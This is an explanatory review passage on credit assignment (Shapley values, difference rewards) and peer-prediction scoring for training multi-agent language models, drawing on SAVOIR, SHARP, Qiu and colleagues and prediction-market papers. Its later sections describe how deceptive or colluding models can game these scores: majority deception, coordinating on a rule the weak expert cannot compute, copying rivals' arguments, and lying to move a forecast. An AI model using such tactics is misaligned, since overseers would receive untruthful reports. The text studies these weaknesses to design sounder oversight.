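Shapley credit was more successful in an experiment on social skills. In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used SOTOPIA, a collection of role-play scenarios in which two models pursue private goals, such as selling furniture above a certain price. They treated each remark by one of the speakers as a separate contributor.

To value a subset of the remarks, SAVOIR keeps only those remarks and the partner's replies to them. Two models then continue the conversation to its end two separate times, and a language model rates the results. Achieving the goal counts for 50% of the rating, the relationship for 30% and sharing knowledge for 20%. Because the conversation continues, a speaker can still make an offer that was removed, so removing a remark lowers the rating only by what the speaker can't recover later.

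SAVOIR scores a sample of subsets and finds the credits φᵢ that best fit

$$v(S) - v(\emptyset) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i, \qquad \text{with weight } \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where v(S) is the average rating for subset S and n is the number of remarks. The weight is largest for subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the remarks. With enough subsets, the fitted credits approach the Shapley values.

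In one dialogue, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. Her four remarks receive credits of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3. The highest credit is for her offer to finish within five minutes and then write him a detailed outline. SAVOIR rescales the credits so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10, so her last remark receives 0 even though it helped slightly.

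Feng and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these scores and used it to train a model with seven billion parameters. They tested the result on 14 difficult scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner:

| How each remark earned credit | Goal score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A language model divided the credit | 6.68 |
| Value of each remark by itself | 6.89 |
| Shapley value without simulated continuations | 6.96 |
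| Shapley value with simulated continuations | 7.18 |

The third row is hard to interpret. According to the description, every subset received the score of the finished dialogue. Adding a remark would then never change the score, and every Shapley value would be zero, so the actual procedure must have been different. Comparing the second and fourth rows is clearer, and suggests that averaging over subsets raised the score by 0.29 points over valuing each remark alone. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, SAVOIR's lead over the first method shrank from 0.50 points to 0.10.

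These results do not contradict the medical ones. Keeping a good relationship is part of the goal in a social dialogue, so it is reasonable to credit remarks that smooth the conversation. SAVOIR's comparisons also leave out the difference reward. Feng and colleagues could have added it without running more simulations, because their sample always includes the full dialogue and every version with one remark missing.

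### When two agents make the same decisive point

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, is named after Shapley credit but uses difference rewards, so its good results are evidence for difference rewards.

When two workers find the same decisive fact, each gets a difference reward of 0 instead of a Shapley value of 1/2. SHARP also gives each worker the team's reward, and it weights both rewards by 0.9. Ignoring the small reward for valid tool calls, a worker who finds the decisive fact alone gets 1.8. If two workers find it, each gets 0.9, whereas Shapley credit would give each 1.35. Training compares each agent's reward across several attempts at a question, so it would favor a worker's attempts where no one else found the fact, even though the worker did equally good work when someone else found it too.

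The planner assigns the tasks and is rewarded in proportion to its workers' average positive credit. If it sends two workers to check the same fact and both succeed, it gets no credit for the assignment. This discourages wasted effort, but it also discourages independent confirmation.

After training, 13.0% of workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, which leaves about 83% with none. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of these were redundant or neutral. Some may have been redundant only because another worker found the same decisive fact. Negative credit can be misleading too. One question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, but the paper presents that worker as an example of a harmful one.

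Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, state that an agent who duplicates another's work earns almost no Shapley credit. That is true of the difference reward, but the Shapley value divides the credit equally between the copies. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, prove this for a model that writes several solutions to one problem and earns a group score for covering different correct approaches. If M correct solutions are identical and there are no others, each one's credit is

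$$\phi = \frac{1}{M}\log(1+\eta M), \qquad D = \log\frac{1+\eta M}{1+\eta(M-1)}$$

under the Shapley value and the difference reward respectively, where η is a constant in the group score. With η = 1 and four copies, the Shapley value gives each copy 0.40 and the difference reward gives it 0.22. The difference reward can therefore give too little credit to a good approach because the model found it repeatedly.

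In their training experiment, replacing the Shapley value with the difference reward lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 48.2%, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right fell from 66.5% to 64.1%. The ranking was the reverse in the medical consultations, though the gaps here are small and again have no error bars. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, so repeated approaches were probably common. The score also explicitly rewarded variety, while a consultation needs one disease at the top of the list.

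The two rules can disagree even without sampling noise. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, applied both to three agents that answered different parts of 50 medical questions. The two sets of rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.575, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones.

### What each rule costs

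The number of reruns depends on how many subsets of contributors a rule has to score. These counts include the original discussion:

| Rule | n contributors | 3 contributors | 16 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward | n + 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Shapley value, exact | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 | 65,535 |
| Shapley value, ten random orders | At most 10(n − 1) + 1 | At most 7 | At most 151 |

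With three specialists, the exact Shapley value is practical to compute. In 30 consultations of three turns each, the difference reward would take 270 reruns of a single turn, and the exact Shapley value would take 540. Yang and colleagues propose shortening reruns of whole discussions by replaying the original up to the first turn of a missing agent and generating new text only from there.

SAVOIR credits single remarks, so it has many more contributors. For n remarks it scores 12n + 2 subsets, up to a limit of 200, and simulates two continuations for each. Feng and colleagues say that a dialogue with 16 remarks needs 98 subsets, but their formula gives 194, or 388 simulated continuations. Calculating the credits and training the reward model took about 20 hours on two A100 processors, and the reinforcement learning that followed took 56. The first step is needed only once, because the reward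 model then scores new remarks directly.

SHARP scores masked versions throughout training. Crediting every worker this way almost doubled the time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, and accuracy on one set of questions rose from 47.0% to 50.8%. The trained system also used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100, so a developer who runs it often enough could offset some of the extra training computation.

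Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by having a language model read one discussion, trace which agents' statements support each part of the answer, and calculate Shapley values from those links. Their method agreed better with the exact Shapley ranking than the difference reward did (0.814 against 0.575) and needed about 14 model calls per case instead of 55. But the agents in this test worked separately. In a debate, the language model would also have to judge what one agent would have said without another's argument.

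## Peer prediction, which pays for helping to predict others

The credit rules in the medical and social-skills experiments needed someone to supply a score to divide, but sometimes nobody can. No answer key exists for how good a restaurant is, and the effects of a policy may take decades to appear. A judge's verdict is also a poor basis for rewards when the question is too hard for her. *Peer prediction* needs neither a known answer nor a trusted verdict, because it rewards each person according to how well their report helps to predict someone else's.

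### Why agreement is a poor reward

Paying people for agreeing with each other would be simpler than peer prediction, but it can reward false reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the paper that named peer prediction, explains why. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good one pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A buyer who dislikes hers should conclude that it is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If she is rewarded for matching the next review, she should say she liked the product. Community Notes raters have a similar incentive, since their standing depends on matching a note's final status.

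Under peer prediction, the website uses her review to forecast the next one. It then scores her by the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to what the next buyer says. These are the scores in bits:

| Her review | Forecast that the next buyer likes it | Score if the next buyer likes it | Score if not | Expected score, given that she disliked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked it | 54% | −0.90 | −1.11 | −1.00 |
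| Liked it | 71% | −0.49 | −1.79 | −1.10 |

She now does better by telling the truth, even though the next buyer will probably disagree with her. The site can add a constant so that nobody loses money, and it can multiply the scores to make an honest review worth the effort, though the multiplier may have to be large. In this example, a buyer who tries the product expects to score only 0.035 bits more than one who writes "liked it" without trying it. If she values the effort of trying it at a dollar, the site has to pay about $29 per bit.

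The method fails if a reviewer knows something about the next reviewer that the site doesn't. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser mention an economic model of "Yes Men", in which an employee has her own opinion of a plan and an idea of what her boss will think. If the firm compares her report with her boss's, it can't isolate her own opinion with any scoring formula.

The site also has to know how often good and bad products please people. Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) removed this requirement by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is "more common than collectively predicted". Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) gives the example of ten people choosing between two paintings, where seven prefer A and three prefer B. People who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates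 of how many others share it, so suppose the seven predict that 20% will choose B and the three predict 40%. The average prediction is 26%, but 30% choose B, so B scores better than A even though more people chose A.

People with minority opinions therefore have no reason to hide them. However, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that Prelec's guarantee requires an infinite number of respondents. Later versions of the method work with as few as three.

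### Scoring one model's answer by another's

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question separately. A different, usually weaker model, the *expert*, predicts their answers but never labels them right or wrong.

To score one participant, here called Alice, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions with the answers that Alice and another participant, Bob, gave. They add the new question and Alice's answer to it, and calculate the probability that the expert would produce Bob's answer word for word. They then repeat the calculation without Alice's answers. Her score is

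$$\log_2 \Pr(\text{Bob's answer} \mid \text{Alice's answer}) - \log_2 \Pr(\text{Bob's answer})$$

The procedure does this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up each participant's scores.

If Alice's argument raises the probability of Bob's answer from 0.1 to 0.4, she earns log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, she loses 1 bit. If her argument is correct but leaves the probability at 0.1, she earns 0. The formula is the same as in the logarithmic market scoring rule, except that it uses the probability of Bob's answer rather than that of the true answer.

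### What the proofs guarantee

The basic theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. An honest participant reports the answer it believes, and a dishonest one changes that answer by some rule, such as swapping yes and no. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, no such rule raises a participant's expected score, because changing an answer cannot add information about what the others believe. For the same reason, no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score than honesty does.

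However, another equilibrium can give the same reward as honest reporting. If every participant swapped yes and no and the expert knew it, their answers would predict each other just as well. Honesty also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because participants that share a misconception get the highest reward by reporting it.

A second theorem allows the models to have different beliefs, provided that these come independently from the same distribution. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the number of participants n and the number of experts m are both large enough:

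$$\min(n, m) \ge \frac{16B}{\epsilon}\,\log\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}+\frac{K}{\delta}\right)$$

B is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly one answer can be related to another and one on how much the models' beliefs differ. K is the number of possible answers, ε is the most a model can gain by deceiving, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a question with four possible answers, B = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. Free-form answers would require far more. Smaller groups may still work, but the theorem does not show that they do. The training experiment had only four participants and one expert.

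### Repairing a dishonest model

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to reverse the damage with peer prediction. The participants were four copies of the ordinary Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth their size. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

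They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on quality ratings from a judge, even when the judge was a seven-billion-parameter model.

The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Three of the four participants were honest, so honest answers were in the majority. The model also learned from a fixed collection of answers, so it could not discover tricks as the solvers and critics in debate training did, by trying new responses and seeing which scored highest. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment is evidence that peer prediction can undo deliberate damage, but not that it can make a normal model more truthful.

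### A weak expert can beat a strong one

In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores matched the correctness of individual answers. The participants had between half a billion and eight billion parameters. The table gives the correlation with correctness, both for peer prediction and for a model of the same size that simply rated the answers:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's ratings |
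|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of a weak expert by comparing it to a juror. A juror who can work out the case herself learns little from a witness, so the witness's honesty matters less to her than to a juror who must rely on the testimony. This could explain why the correlation falls to zero with stronger experts, but not why it becomes negative.

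All the correlations in the table are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. Scores averaged by subject correlate better with accuracy, at 0.50 overall. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The researchers also compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, and the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models served as expert and participants. Model size does not fully explain this range. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on 79% of questions, but with a three-billion-parameter Qwen expert, the figure was only 44%. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so a developer still needs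 some answer key.

The number of deceptive participants also matters. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones whenever they made up at least half the group. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to further research.

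### The argument that nobody else has

Peer prediction and the difference reward treat original contributions in opposite ways. The two-coin examples show this most clearly:

| What the speakers hold | Difference reward of each | Peer-prediction reward of each |
|---|---|---|
| The same coin | 0 | 1 bit |
| One coin each | 1 bit | 0 |

Peer prediction rewards reports that are substitutes but not reports that are complements. Suppose two speakers each report the result of a fair coin toss. If both saw the same toss, either report raises the probability of the other from 0.5 to 1, so both speakers are rewarded. If they saw separate tosses and the question is whether the results differ, neither report helps predict the other, so neither speaker is rewarded, even though the two reports together answer the question.

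The same thing can happen to someone who finds a decisive argument alone. Suppose four people check a proof. Three give the same routine reasons for accepting it, and the fourth finds a mistake. If each routine review raises the predicted probability of each of the other two from 0.1 to 0.4, its author earns 4 bits. If the fourth review leaves all three probabilities at 0.1, its author earns nothing. A difference reward would give the fourth reviewer full credit for a correct verdict and the others none. A model trained on these peer-prediction scores would learn to withhold unusual objections and write what the other reviewers will probably write.

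Qiu and colleagues offer a partial answer. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, so a well-informed answer may help the expert predict mistaken ones. In the proof example, the fourth reviewer might explain that line seven looks like a standard step but divides by a number that could be zero. The expert might then predict that the others accepted line seven, and the fourth reviewer would get some reward. But this works only if the fourth reviewer knows roughly everything the others know. It doesn't help the holder of the courier's log, because the log doesn't show what is in the customer's lease.

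### Agreeing on something easier

The standard objection to peer prediction is that people can coordinate without doing the work. In the simplest case, everyone always gives the same answer. One remedy is to have each person review many items and subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. Gao and colleagues describe a version of this in which reviewer i's reward for an item is

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{i and j agree on this item}] - \sum_s F_i(s)\,F_j(s)$$

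Here j is another reviewer of the same item, and F(s) is how often each reviewer gives answer s on items the other hasn't reviewed. Two reviewers who always say "sound" agree every time but get no reward, because they also agree on unrelated items.

This defeats empty agreement but not agreement on the wrong thing. Students grading essays can see at a glance how long an essay is or how many grammatical errors it has. Suppose two students grade a large set of essays, half of which are sound and half of which are long:

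| How both students grade | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on unrelated essays | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| By careful reading | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
| By length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Gao and colleagues prove that no reward formula can solve this problem in general if it depends only on the reports and must work however people's information is distributed. Such a formula can't distinguish reports based on careful reading from reports based on a low-effort signal. If it rewards one pattern of agreement more than another, then in some task the low-effort signal will produce the better-rewarded pattern. If careful reading takes effort, people do better by reporting the low-effort signal even when both signals produce the same pattern.

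The theorems of Qiu and colleagues don't rule out this kind of coordination, because they assume that participants can change their own answers but can't base them on something else that all of them can see. Suppose a question has ten plausible answers, and the participants choose one by a shared rule that is too complicated for the expert to compute. The expert gives each answer a probability of 0.1 until it sees one participant's choice, and then predicts that the others will match. Each participant can earn up to 3.3 bits for each of the other participants without trying to answer correctly. This is easier with a weaker expert, because more rules are too complicated for it to compute.

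Gao and colleagues recommend occasional checks by someone reliable, such as a teaching assistant. With some probability, the assistant grades the essay too, and the student's reward depends on agreeing with the assistant. Otherwise the student receives a fixed amount. If careful reading costs 1 unit of effort and raises the expected reward for a checked essay by 10, checking just over 10% of essays makes careful reading worthwhile, whatever other students do. They prove that for every general-purpose peer-prediction method they examined, replacing the fixed amount with a peer-prediction reward would not reduce the number of checks needed. The checks would have to persuade students to leave a group that is coordinating successfully, which is harder than persuading one student to work. (For some of the methods, the proof needs an additional condition on the scoring formula.)

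Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which participants reported truthfully, and one from 2014 in which they coordinated on uninformative answers.

### Markets that use a later forecast

One way to make a peer a better substitute for the truth is to choose one who knows more. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do this by scoring each participant in a market against the last one. Participants announce probabilities in turn, and after each announcement the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the last participant gives the possible answers probabilities rᵢ, participant t receives

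$$\sum_i r_i \log_2 \frac{q_{t,i}}{q_{t-1,i}}$$

where q_{t,i} is the probability that participant t gave to answer i. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.24 bits if the last forecast is 80%, and loses 0.25 bits if it is 40%.

Participants may gain by lying because they can influence the forecast that decides their reward. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the forecast starts at 50%. The first participant has evidence that justifies either 49% or 99%, and the second participant knows almost nothing. If the evidence justifies 49%, the first participant earns practically nothing by saying so. If they say 99% instead, the second participant believes them and also says about 99%, and the lie earns 0.92 bits.

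To prevent this, the market pays the last k participants a fixed fee. Everyone whose reward depends on the last forecast then has at least k people after them, whose independent evidence outweighs one person's lie. For witnesses who are each right 80% of the time, the paper's formula gives k = 6. A sponsor who wants about 20 scored forecasts would then close the market with probability 1/26 after each announcement.

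If everyone announces the same number, nobody after the first participant earns anything from the scores, so participants have little reason to coordinate this way. But Srinivasan and colleagues show that if the market instead scored each participant against someone a fixed, even number of places later, participants could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited rewards.

This design also largely solves the problem of the unique argument, because the last participant has seen the effect of every earlier contribution. If the photograph of the parcel moves the forecast from 20% to 90%, and the last participant also says 90%, the person who presented it earns 1.65 bits even though nobody else had a photograph. Someone who presented a forged photograph would earn the same unless later participants had enough evidence against it.

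But the proof assumes that participants' pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is known, which makes them substitutes. So it doesn't cover the log and the lease, or the two coins. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them perfectly.

Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. *Self-resolving information markets* reports a laboratory test of an earlier, simpler design, in which people traded much as in an ordinary market. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more skeptical and compares such a market to a bubble, since nothing outside it determines what a share is worth. It also describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organizers paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long, and the market's predictions proved correct for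 75% of them. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so this is weak evidence of how people behave when they know that only other forecasts count.

### Reviews and arguments

Peer prediction originally worked only for simple reports, such as ratings or multiple-choice answers, because someone had to calculate the probability of each possible report. Language models can estimate these probabilities for ordinary prose. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) presents two ways to do this for written feedback, such as reviews of products or scientific papers. In both, a language model uses one person's review to predict another's. If its predictions are accurate enough, working hard and reporting honestly is approximately an equilibrium.

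The second method also gives the model a synopsis of the item under review, such as a paper's abstract. A reviewer then gets little credit for points that anyone could have taken from the abstract. This addresses shared signals that take little effort to obtain, but only those that the designer can identify and include in the synopsis. On reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the scores separated human reviews, GPT-4 reviews and GPT-3.5 reviews. The synopsis method penalized the AI-written reviews more effectively than the first method did.

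Reviews and reasoned answers resemble arguments because they give reasons for a conclusion. Qiu and colleagues scored each model's reasoning along with its final answer, and the reasoning made up most of the text. But their participants, like conference reviewers, wrote separately, and none of these experiments scored arguments written in reply to one another.

In a debate, the same score would reward copying, because a speaker who has read Bob's argument can repeat it. The expert would then predict Bob's words almost perfectly, and if those words originally had a probability of 0.1, the copier would earn about 3.3 bits. A designer could prevent this by having all speakers submit their opening arguments before reading anyone else's, and scoring only those openings. Rebuttals would then need a different reward, because speakers have to know an argument before they can rebut it.
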